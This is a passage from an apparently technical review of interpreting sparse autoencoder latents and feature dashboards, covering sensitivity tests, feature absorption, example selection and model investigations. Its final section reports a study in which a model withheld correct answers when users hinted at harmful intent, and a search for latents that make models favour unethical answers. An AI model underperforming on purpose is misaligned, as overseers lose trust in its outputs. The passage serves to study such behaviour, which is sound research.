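Earlier work at Anthropic estimated sensitivity by using a latent's description to find relevant passages in a dataset. A low score is then ambiguous, because the latent may fail to fire on its concept or the description may be too broad. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not using descriptions. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short extracts, the ten with the strongest activations and five others sampled with a preference for strong activations. They asked it to write ten new texts that kept whatever the extracts had in common and varied only what varied among them. A latent's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

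The researchers drew 10,000 latents at random from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 were common enough to study and still fired on at least 90 per cent of their own extracts after the extracts were shortened. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the exceptions included latents that scored well on the usual automated test of descriptions. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer and eight that fired on none.

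Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a latent's sensitivity. A latent with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would score 50 per cent or less about 3 per cent of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82 latents that scored that low. It would score 20 per cent or less only about once in 13,000 tries, so chance can't explain the 23 that did. A score of zero is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 25 per cent. For three of the eight latents at zero, the cause may be that the new texts began with the trigger, so the model had no context before it.

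The new texts might also have failed to capture the pattern in the originals. Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, people rated 79 per cent "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one seemed unrelated. They gave the same "indistinguishable" rating to 83 per cent of the texts that did activate the latent, though there were only 24 of these. At least one annotator was a co-author.

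Some of these latents may respond reliably to a narrower concept than people noticed, but a dashboard reader's predictions would still be wrong. The test is also lenient, because it counts any activation above zero and uses new texts that stay close to examples that are mostly the strongest. A reader who labels a latent "harmful requests" will expect it to fire on many requests that look nothing like those examples.

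Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents and 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The gap remained even though the filters had already removed 79 per cent of latents from the largest dictionaries and 51 per cent from the smaller ones. Part of the loss came from latents that stopped firing when the researchers cut their examples to about 20 tokens. A panel with short windows can therefore show extracts that would not activate the unit on their own.

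### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this feature absorption. They studied latents that track the first letter of a token, because the right answer is known for every token. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is a good detector of tokens that start with S, with an F₁ score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

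To find out which latent carried the information about the letter, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise tokens that start with S and took its weights as the "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with this direction is only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set one latent at a time to zero. Removing latent 1085 lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5, according to the survey by Shi and colleagues. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

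The cause is the penalty that keeps latents inactive. Suppose that 25 per cent of tokens start with S, and that a fifth of those, 5 per cent of all tokens, are the word "short". Let s and h be perpendicular directions of length one for the two concepts, so the model's state is s on an ordinary S token and s + h on "short". An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both states perfectly in two ways:

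| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Penalty on an ordinary S token | Penalty on "short" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | direction s, fires on every S token | direction h, fires on "short" | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | direction s, fires on S tokens except "short" | direction s + h, fires on "short" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The absorbed version has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. (If every direction must have length one, latent 2 has to fire at √2 and the average penalty is 0.27, which is still lower.) Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with these frequencies. When the two concepts occurred independently, each got its own clean latent. When one occurred only with the other, the general latent did not fire on inputs containing both. The directions in this example don't interfere with each other, so absorption doesn't depend on superposition.

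No reader would guess from either page that latent 6510 fires on tokens that start with S, except for "short". Its strongest examples are all tokens that start with S, and those of latent 1085 are all forms of "short". Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several latents, is easier to spot. In another dictionary, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L", and a reader can see both rules from the examples.

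Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 35 per cent and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that the rates depend on thresholds set by hand, that nobody has reported the measure's false-positive rate, and that the tests cover only first letters. Absorption probably does not fully explain low sensitivity. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, was the only design in one benchmark whose absorption did not worsen with size, but Tian and colleagues found that its sensitivity still fell as the dictionary grew.

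### How much weak activations matter

The panel also leaves out the lower part of the activation range. This would do little harm if weak activations hardly affected the model, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether that is true.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed the channels of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they measured how much the removal changed the network's accuracy and loss. They then ranked the images by the channel's activation and calculated what share of the channel's total effect came from the top-ranked images. The last column compares the average effect of the images in each row with the average over all images.

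| Images included, strongest first | Share of the channel's total effect | Effect per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 1.5 |

An image that strongly activates the channel matters more than an average one, but such images are so rare that a panel of 15 covers about 0.25% of what the channel does. The strongest images can also suggest the wrong concept. Channel 136 in the network's last group of layers responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals.

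Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a channel by a weighted list of concepts instead of one phrase. The predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that concept cᵢ is in the image and wᵢ is its weight. For channel 136, the largest weights are 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled. They fit the weights to the whole activation range. When they put predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones, these lists scored more than three times as high as earlier methods' descriptions.

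The case for ignoring weak activations comes from Tigges and colleagues. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose in each layer. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, where activations are strongly negative. Strong activations were also easier to describe. In that range, activations predicted from a written description undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing a neuron.

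The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither supports showing only the strongest examples. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons on each token means keeping the average neuron on 7.8 per cent of tokens. Over a million tokens, that is 78,000 activations, and a dashboard shows about 20. A page that lists only the highest activations also hides the influence at the 3rd percentile. The Goodfire result is a reason to leave out the weakest activations, but the strong activations that matter still outnumber the examples shown by thousands to one.

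Some disagreement remains. In ResNet-50, the top 10 per cent of images accounted for less than a third of a channel's effect, whereas in the Qwen model the outer 6 per cent of activations accounted for most of it. Several differences between the studies could contribute:

- Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel's activation over the whole image. A small object that excites the channel strongly in one corner gives a low average, so some of their "weak" images contain strong local activations.
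- They added up the size of the effect on each image regardless of its direction. Goodfire measured the change in average loss, in which small improvements on some tokens cancel small losses on others.
- The Qwen result doesn't cover the whole model. Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, and that the model needs 12 per cent if all of them compete in one ranking.
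- Smaller models in the Gemma 3 family needed a larger share of their neurons for the same rise in loss, so a network as small as ResNet-50 might well depend on more of its activations.

The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is also an average, so a few tokens could account for most of it. If it all came from one token in a hundred, and those tokens had typical losses before, their loss would almost quadruple. Someone explaining the model's usual predictions could reasonably ignore weak activations, but someone looking for rare behaviour would need to know which tokens got worse.

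Most of the evidence on weak activations of SAE latents concerns whether people and models can recognise them. A latent's theme usually becomes harder to recognise at lower activations, as it did in the intruder tests that drew extracts from different deciles and in the image experiments with less extreme queries. Evaluators can build a view of how much weak activations matter into their scores. One measure in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread weights each result by the latent's activation relative to its maximum, much as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic latent. A latent can score highly on such a measure without being easy to interpret at a typical activation.

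### Who chose the unit

Authors naturally choose clear units for their figures. If only one latent in a thousand had a perfect page, a dictionary of a million latents would still have a thousand perfect pages. Shi and colleagues describe the safety-related latents that Anthropic published for Claude 3 Sonnet as "selected successes". These examples show that such latents exist, but not how well they would detect deception or dangerous requests in practice, or how many other latents look as clear.

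Ordinary pages are often much less clear than the strongest examples. One Neuronpedia page for a latent in Qwen3-32B lists "alore", "inator" and "ernet" among the promoted tokens, each with a value of 0.09, so no token stands out. The latent fires on 0.015 per cent of tokens, or about 300 times in the dashboard's sample of 2.1 million. Another Neuronpedia page shows a latent that fires on 7.2 per cent of tokens, promotes "osaurus", "anymore" and "Pradesh", and suppresses "sprinkled" and "Neuroscience". Neither table would make a good figure, though both latents may have a clear role that is not visible in the logit-effect table.

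Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 latents at random. Of these, 1,347 passed the filters and scored at least 0.9 on the automated test, and 1,265 of those also fired on more than half of the new texts. About one latent in eight was therefore shown to be common, easy to describe and reasonably sensitive. The true share of good latents is probably higher, because the filters removed rare latents and those that need a long context, some of which may be clear. Even so, a page opened at random probably won't look like the ones in papers.

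Readers can sample latents themselves with the random-feature button on Neuronpedia. It helps to decide in advance how many pages to open and to record the failures as well as the successes. If 12 of 20 random pages have a clear theme, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 39 and 78 per cent. That range is wide, but a figure showing three chosen latents gives no estimate of the share.

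### Signs of a misleading display

| Sign | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is much more common than the unit's firing | The unit misses most occurrences | Divide the firing rate by the concept's frequency to get the highest possible sensitivity |
| An obvious case never appears among the examples | A more specific latent has absorbed it | Type the case into the text box and see which latents fire |
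| An extract doesn't activate the unit when pasted in alone | The cause lies outside the window | Restore the earlier text a little at a time |
| Every example is close to the maximum | The unit responds to something else at ordinary strengths | Read examples drawn from the middle of the range |
| A neuron's page shows only positive activations | Half of its strong effects are missing | Read the most negative activations too |
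| All the examples come from one kind of text | The label depends on the corpus | Collect examples from a second corpus |
| The unit comes from a figure or a search | It is clearer than most | Open 20 random pages from the same dictionary |

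## Choosing examples by rule: prototypes, criticisms and teaching sets

Opening pages at random gives a fair picture of a dictionary, but each page still shows only a few examples, chosen by a simple rule that is usually based on activation strength. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make models understandable to their users, has studied the more general question of which ten examples would best let a reader infer the rest, if there is room for only ten.

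### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed showing two sorts of example. Prototypes are typical of the data, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, picks both using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of examples differ. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For n examples and a subset S of m prototypes,

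MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is the same for every subset. The second lowers the total when the prototypes resemble the data as a whole, and the third raises it when they resemble one another. The best subset therefore covers the data with prototypes that differ from one another.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples from 100, so the method searches greedily, adding whichever example lowers the MMD most at each step. The paper proves that this gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible score under certain conditions. These conditions, listed in Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper, are very strict. With 100 examples, the similarity between any two must be less than about one in a million. Data like that has no clusters to summarise, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a dashboard, though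 greedy search is still a sensible heuristic.

To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{j∈S} k(x, xⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to all the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes underrepresent examples like x, and a large negative value means they overrepresent them. MMD-critic picks criticisms from the examples outside S, favoring those with the largest absolute values. It also adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, which is higher when the criticisms differ from one another.

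### Six examples of one latent

Suppose a latent fires on six extracts that contain the word "court", three about sport and three about institutions. For simplicity, each extract has a position on a line that represents its subject. The kernel exp(−d²/2) gives the similarity of two extracts, where d is the distance between their positions. Extracts one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, extracts two units apart have a similarity of 0.14, and extracts from different groups have almost none.

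| Extract | Activation | Position | Witness value when the page shows the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final on a clay court | 9.1 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Booking a tennis court | 8.8 | 1 | −0.37 |
| A badminton court | 8.5 | 2 | −0.29 |
| A county court hearing | 6.2 | 7 | 0.27 |
| An appeal court ruling | 5.9 | 8 | 0.29 |
| A king's court | 5.1 | 10 | 0.19 |

A page with the three strongest examples shows only sport, so a reader would call the unit a sports-court detector. The witness function flags the appeal court ruling because the ruling's average similarity to all six extracts is (0.61 + 1 + 0.14) / 6, or 0.29, while its similarity to the three on the page is nearly zero.

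If there is room for a second criticism, the method selects the king's court, which shows the reader that the latent isn't limited to law. The county court hearing has a higher value, but it closely resembles the appeal ruling. The determinant term lowers the score of that pair by 0.46, and lowers the score of the appeal ruling paired with the king's court by only 0.02.

The greedy search for three prototypes picks the tennis booking, then the appeal ruling, then the king's court. These have an MMD² of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the top three. Two other sets of three would reach 0.07, but the search can't find them because it never drops an example it has already picked.

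The method ignores activation strength once an extract is in the pool, so a weak and possibly meaningless activation counts as much as a strong one. A rule can balance activation strength against coverage. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) does something similar when choosing five of the 100 training examples that most influenced one of a model's outputs. The five most influential included several nearly identical prompts, so the rule also considers coverage, with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0.25 the selection kept two of the redundant prompts, at 0.5 and 0.75 it kept one, and at 1 it kept none of the original five. A dashboard could use activation strength in place of influence.

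The selection also depends on the kernel. If the kernel groups extracts by subject while the unit responds to grammar, the criticisms will show variety unrelated to the unit. People can also judge similarity by the wrong feature when they read the examples. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) warns that a person may think two examples are alike because of their colour when the model is using their shape.

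### Whether criticisms help people

Kim and colleagues tested their method on four men. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new image to assign to one of the groups. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All the images, 100 per species | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
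| Prototypes | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

The last three conditions used the same number of images, so criticisms didn't do better just because participants saw more of them. However, each participant answered only 18 questions that counted. If the conditions shared the 72 answers equally, criticisms beat prototypes alone by about two answers, and the gap between prototypes and random images is about four. Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned a larger one.

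The pilot also didn't test whether the rule for choosing criticisms matters. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers pointed out in the published reviews (2016) that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms.

A later experiment in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) asked people to assign images to classes after seeing sets of examples chosen in different ways. With MMD-critic's sets, people were right 53 per cent of the time from prototypes alone and 51 per cent with criticisms. The researchers also built sets by ranking images according to how many small adversarial changes it took to alter the classifier's decision. With these, people were right 55 per cent of the time without criticisms and 57 per cent with them. Criticisms therefore helped only in the adversarial sets, although the paper concludes that they always help. Even that gain could be chance,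 since the reported spread on each figure is about three points.

There is better evidence for choosing examples that contrast two groups. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* used an MMD-based objective to pick articles that show how groups of documents differ. Crowd workers who saw these articles were on average 7 per cent more accurate at classifying new ones than workers who saw any alternative selection. This is closer to a dashboard reader's task, because predicting a unit means telling the texts that activate it from those that don't. MMD-critic applied to activating examples can show how varied they are, but not what separates them from texts that don't activate the unit.

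### Choosing examples as a teacher would

Summarising a set of examples and teaching the rule behind it can require different examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of teaching "even numbers" with three numbers. Random draws from the even numbers would produce {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} equally often, but someone who saw the first set would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

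Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this idea into a pair of equations, an approach known as Bayesian teaching. A teacher who wants to convey a hypothesis h chooses the examples d with probability

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help updates their belief by Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

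P(h) is the probability the learner gave the hypothesis before seeing any examples. α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the hypothesis, and when it is very large, the teacher always picks the most helpful ones. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers start from random sampling and apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

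EleutherAI's latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows why such a teacher would include texts on which the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a reader considers three hypotheses equally likely. The table shows which of them are consistent with each extract.

| Extract | Latent | Fires on every "stop" | Fires on "stop" after a negation | Fires on any verb after a negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
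| don't stop | fires | survives | survives | survives |
| won't stop | fires | survives | survives | survives |
| the bus stop | silent | ruled out | survives | survives |
| don't go | silent | survives | survives | ruled out |
| a red apple | silent | survives | survives | survives |

After the first two extracts, the correct hypothesis still has a probability of one third. Adding "the bus stop" raises it to one half, and adding "don't go" as well raises it to 1. The apple extract doesn't change it. If a teacher with α = 1 picks two of the five extracts for a learner who assumes they were picked at random, the pair of near misses is the most likely choice. But that pair would work only for a reader who already had these three hypotheses in mind, and a real reader needs activating examples to think of them.

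People choose examples much as the model predicts. In one of Shafto and colleagues' experiments, 18 students had to convey the position of a rectangle by marking points as inside or outside it. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners and 97 per cent of the outside points were close to the boundary. In another, 28 students chose three lines to teach the range of lengths in a set of 27. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one, whereas random draws would usually have given three medium lines. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied a task closer to reading a latent, in which people taught text patterns using strings that did or didn't match. Their helpful examples were clustered, unlike independent draws.

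### What a reader infers from the selection rule

The theory's account of the learner matters even for dashboards that show no texts where the latent doesn't fire. Suppose that one in ten occurrences of "stop" follows a negation, and that a reader knows the examples are random draws from the latent's activations. An example with a negation is then ten times as likely if the latent needs the negation as if it fires on every "stop", and three such examples are a thousand times as likely. The reader can therefore rule out the hypothesis that the latent fires on every "stop", because examples like "the bus stop" never appear.

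The same reasoning fails for a panel of the strongest examples, since "the bus stop" could be missing only because it activates the latent weakly. It also fails for rare cases. Random draws may never show whether the latent fires on "don't halt", because the phrase is too uncommon for its absence to mean much, but deliberately including it as a near miss would settle the question.

Shafto and colleagues showed that people take into account how examples were selected. They gave 84 people three example lines and asked how likely other lines were to belong to the same category. Some were told that a teacher had chosen the examples and others that they were random, regardless of how they had actually been chosen. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the examples generalised less broadly. A dashboard reader who assumes the strongest examples were chosen to be helpful will probably make the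 same adjustment and give the unit too narrow a label. Printing the selection rule on the dashboard would let readers correct for it.

Applying the teacher's equation to a unit is difficult because nobody knows the correct hypothesis in advance. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) avoids this problem for an image classifier. Without stating the rule, its method selects four of about 100,000 training images that would lead a simulated learner to classify a new image as the network does. However, the simulated learner shares the network's weights, so the method assumes that people see images as the network does.

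A dashboard could adapt this by using a language model as the learner and choosing the examples that best help it predict activations on other texts. A greedy search for ten examples among 100 would take 955 trials per unit, which is practical for a few units but not for a million. The resulting set would suit a language model, and people might need different examples.

Bayesian teaching also gives the reader a less active role than a dashboard does. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which applies the theory to AI systems, assumes that the learner is passive. A dashboard reader with a live text box can type "the bus stop" without waiting for a teacher to provide it, though this helps only if the reader thinks of the right alternative.

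### Typical examples, comparisons and expertise

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports the largest user study, with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a network tries to recognise it. When the network failed, some users saw typical training drawings of the object they had meant to draw, and others saw training drawings that resembled their own. Users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Seeing drawings that resembled their own didn't always improve users' opinions, possibly because those drawings exposed the network's limitations.

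Cai and colleagues measured how people felt about the system, not whether they could predict its behaviour, so their result doesn't favour typical examples for dashboards. A display that shows a unit's limits is useful even if readers are less impressed.

When people select examples themselves, they mix typical cases with extreme ones. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults cartoon aliens that varied smoothly between two extremes and asked which they would use to teach someone the species. The most popular choice was the midpoint when they were allowed one example, both ends when they were allowed two, and both ends and the midpoint when they were allowed three.

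The researchers compared these choices with several rules. Ranking aliens by their average similarity to all the others produced near-duplicates from the middle of the range, much as a list of top examples can. The rules that matched people best included facility location, which chooses S to maximise

Σᵢ max_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

so that every example is close to at least one on display. For the six "court" extracts, the top three score 3.0 out of 6 on this measure, and the greedy prototypes score 4.8. The study covers how people prefer to teach, and it didn't test whether anyone learned more from their choices.

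The reader's background also matters. Ford and Keane (2022) found in a study of 96 people that knowledge of the subject greatly changed how they understood example-based explanations. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier evidence that cases near a boundary often teach more than those closest to the case being explained, but argues that non-experts should see clear, representative examples first. Every reader is a novice about an unfamiliar unit, so a dashboard might work best if it showed prototypes first and then near misses.

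### What researchers have applied to network units

Quantile panels are the most common way to vary the examples, but they vary activation strength, not content. They would show both groups in the "court" example only because sport activates that latent more strongly. If the two groups had the same range of activations, five draws from each band could still miss a rare group, whereas facility location is designed to cover such groups.

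*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also compared example sets, using neurons in models that handle both images and text. A model described each neuron from either five of its 20 strongest examples or five random ones. Descriptions from the strongest examples scored higher in simulation (0.240 versus 0.149 for neurons that respond to text). But the random examples came from all 23,000 image–text pairs, so many probably didn't activate the neuron, and the study tested both descriptions only on other examples from the top 20.

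Contrasting images come closer to Bayesian teaching. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, a method that looks for images where the activation of the unit under study is below its average but the rest of the network's representation closely matches that of the strongly activating images (a dot product of at least 0.7).

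For one unit, the strongest images showed komondors, which are white dogs with corded coats, and FALCON took the words "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" from matching captions. The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog". These images are near misses like those a teacher would choose, with nearness defined by the network's own representation. But they rule out only one kind of mistake. A reader left with "shaggy", "coat" and "corded" might still expect the unit to fire on a rug, and none of the images shown tests that.

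FALCON uses the contrasting images to prune words, and its human study evaluated the resulting words. Participants saw both sets of images and judged 84 per cent of the words relevant to the strongly activating images but not to the contrasting ones. Across 115 units, they preferred FALCON's words to those of two older methods 86 per cent of the time. The instructions favoured FALCON because participants were asked to choose the words that best fitted one set and not the other, which is what FALCON optimises for. Participants were not asked to predict how a unit would respond to a new image.

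In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) generate the contrasting image instead of searching for one. They argue that when categories differ only in fine details, the images that activate a latent most strongly can't show which detail it represents. They therefore raise or lower the latent in the network's representation of a picture and decode the result back into an image. The reader can then compare two versions of the same picture, which comes close to an ideal near miss. However, any change the decoder tends to add would look like part of the latent's meaning.

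For language models, researchers have mostly used near misses to score descriptions rather than to write them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a language model described each latent from 30 activating examples, ten from each third of the activation range. The researchers then tested the description against texts that had similar meanings but did not activate the latent. To find these texts, they joined all the activating examples into one string, computed its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and searched for non-activating passages with similar embeddings. This may work badly for a latent with two unrelated groups of examples, such as tennis and law, because the combined embedding might match neither.

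Delisle and Tan drew their hard cases from texts on which a latent with a similar direction fires but the one under test does not. In both studies, the model that wrote the description never saw texts on which the latent did not fire. Bayesian teaching implies that these were the most useful examples to show it, but they were used only to test the description. Near misses should be included both when writing the description and when testing it, with different texts for each.

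No published study has compared these rules by how well they help people predict when a network unit activates. The available evidence comes from animal breeds, sketches and news articles, or from language models standing in for readers. A straightforward experiment would show people the same number of examples for each unit, chosen by strength, by quantile, by facility location or as prototypes with near misses, and ask them which of two similar new texts activates it. If accuracy were around 70 per cent, detecting a gain of ten points between two rules would take about 300 independent answers per rule, and a gain of five points about 1,250. Answers about the same unit aren't independent, so the experiment would need more, but still well within the scale of Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine image models.

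## Using dashboards to investigate a model

An investigation usually starts with something a model does, such as giving wrong answers or hiding a goal, rather than with a particular unit. A dictionary has too many latents for the investigator to read every dashboard, so they first use another method to choose a short list. The dashboards for those latents suggest what they respond to, and an experiment then tests whether they cause the behaviour.

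### From a behaviour to an intervention

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose. They collected 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all 129 correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1 per cent) with it. Because both versions contain the same question, a latent that responds to the question's subject fires on both, and comparing them singles out latents that respond to the intent.

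The researchers traced the errors to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and it takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Latents for detecting harm affected the keys and a latent for refusal affected the query, which together reduced the heads' attention to the correct option.

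Finally, the researchers steered the model against that one refusal latent. Accuracy rose from about 48 to 93 per cent (about 120 questions), as the model recovered 58 of its 67 lost answers. The model could have scored about 48 per cent by guessing between two options, so that score alone doesn't show whether it was withholding answers or no longer had them. The recovery suggests that it still had them, because suppressing one refusal latent is unlikely to supply missing facts.

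This intervention is evidence that the latent contributes to the wrong answers, but not that "refusal" is the right name for it. Intervening on a latent for suspicion of the user might have restored the correct answers just as well. Names like these usually come from activating examples and need a separate test, such as checking whether the latent also fires when the model declines a request outright.

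Steering can also change more than the investigator intended. A separate study by Anthropic found that latents that seemed related to gender bias also significantly affected age bias, which would be hard to predict from the latents' activating examples. An investigator should therefore measure some behaviours outside the hypothesis, and repeat the steering with a random direction of the same length.

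### Making the short list

One way to choose which units to investigate is to steer with each candidate and measure the effect. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* uses this method to search for latents that make a model favour unethical answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet containing $500. They steered with each latent at several strengths and recorded how much the probability of the letter of the unethical answer changed. For a smaller set of latents, they also had the steered model answer open-ended questions and used another model to grade the answers for alignment and coherence. They used dashboards after this causal test, so they did not pick latents just because their examples looked sinister.

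Another way to choose which units to inspect is to trace influence backwards from an output. Arora and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for neurons, producing a short list of those that helped to cause a particular behaviour.

A third option, for models that sort texts into categories, is to rank latents by the model's errors. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that does this. Its example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology, and the dictionary has 6,144 latents. For each latent, the tool collects the articles in which it fires on at least one token and compares the model's categories with the correct ones. A user can then find, for example, the latents that fire mostly on science articles that the model mistook for business.

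Ranking thousands of latents by error rate will put some of them near the top by luck. Suppose the model misclassifies 5 per cent of articles at random. If a latent fires on only three articles, the chance that all three are errors is one in 8,000. With 6,144 such latents, there is a better than even chance that at least one has an error rate of 100 per cent. SAEfarer shows each latent's firing frequency beside its error rate, which helps users discount such cases.

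### What five readers asked for

Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each joined a two-hour video call with a tutorial and practice questions, then explored the news model for 30 minutes and gave feedback in an interview. The students generally liked the tool and found the rankings helpful.

The students' complaints apply to most dashboards. The extracts were often too short to show what a latent responded to. Some latents had high error rates, and their extracts made the model's confusion look reasonable, but without the whole article the students couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Copying an extract into the tool's test box could give different activations from those displayed, because the latent had responded partly to text outside the extract. Some students doubted the autoencoder because they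 couldn't interpret certain latents or reproduce their behaviour.

Most of them also wanted to see every latent that fires on a given text, and three wanted to search for latents by the tokens that activate them. An investigator often has one puzzling text and wants to know about all the units that fire on it, but each dashboard describes a single unit across many texts.

A pilot with five students and no comparison group is enough to find faults in an interface. But this one didn't measure how well the students understood the latents, so it can't show that the tool led them to correct conclusions about the model.

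### Examples against a sentence

The fastest way to get through a short list of units is to read an automated description of each one. A panel of 20 extracts of 32 tokens holds about 480 words, which takes nearly two and a half minutes to read at 200 words a minute. At that rate, reading the panels for 100 latents takes about four hours, while reading 100 descriptions of 15 words takes less than eight minutes.

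Relying on an automated description saves time, but a wrong description can mislead an investigation. Neuronpedia hosts the dictionary from the search for misaligned personas, and its page for latent 73997 in layer 11 has two automated descriptions. One is "Code/syntax related". The other is about the language of refusals and policies on harmful content, including words such as "racism" and "toxic". A safety auditor would skip the latent after reading the first description but might study it for a day after reading the second. Different language models or methods can describe the same latent this differently, and an investigator has to check its activations to decide between the descriptions.

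Even a correct one-sentence description of a latent leaves out detail. "Base64" is true of all three of Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents but doesn't distinguish them. A careful reader can find the differences in their activating examples.

A one-sentence description has the advantage of stating a generalization that can be tested. If the description is "refusals of harmful requests", anyone can write a new refusal and check whether the latent fires. With a set of examples, readers have to infer the generalization themselves, and careful readers may infer different ones or disagree about whether there is any pattern. It therefore makes sense to use descriptions to search a dictionary, then read the examples for each promising unit and write down a prediction before testing it.

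The SAEfarer pilot can't show which format helps people more, because the students worked from extracts. A direct test would give some people only examples, others only a description, and others both, then compare how accurately and quickly each group predicted activations on new texts, including near misses.

### Agents that read the same examples

Language-model agents now do much of the dashboard reading. Tigges and colleagues had agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them, then scored the descriptions with four kinds of test: detection, classifying activations by mode, simulation and writing new inputs. An agent can read 50 dashboards without tiring, and it can check a guess by running the model on new text. But if it sees only the strongest examples, it will miss the same things as a person who sees only those.

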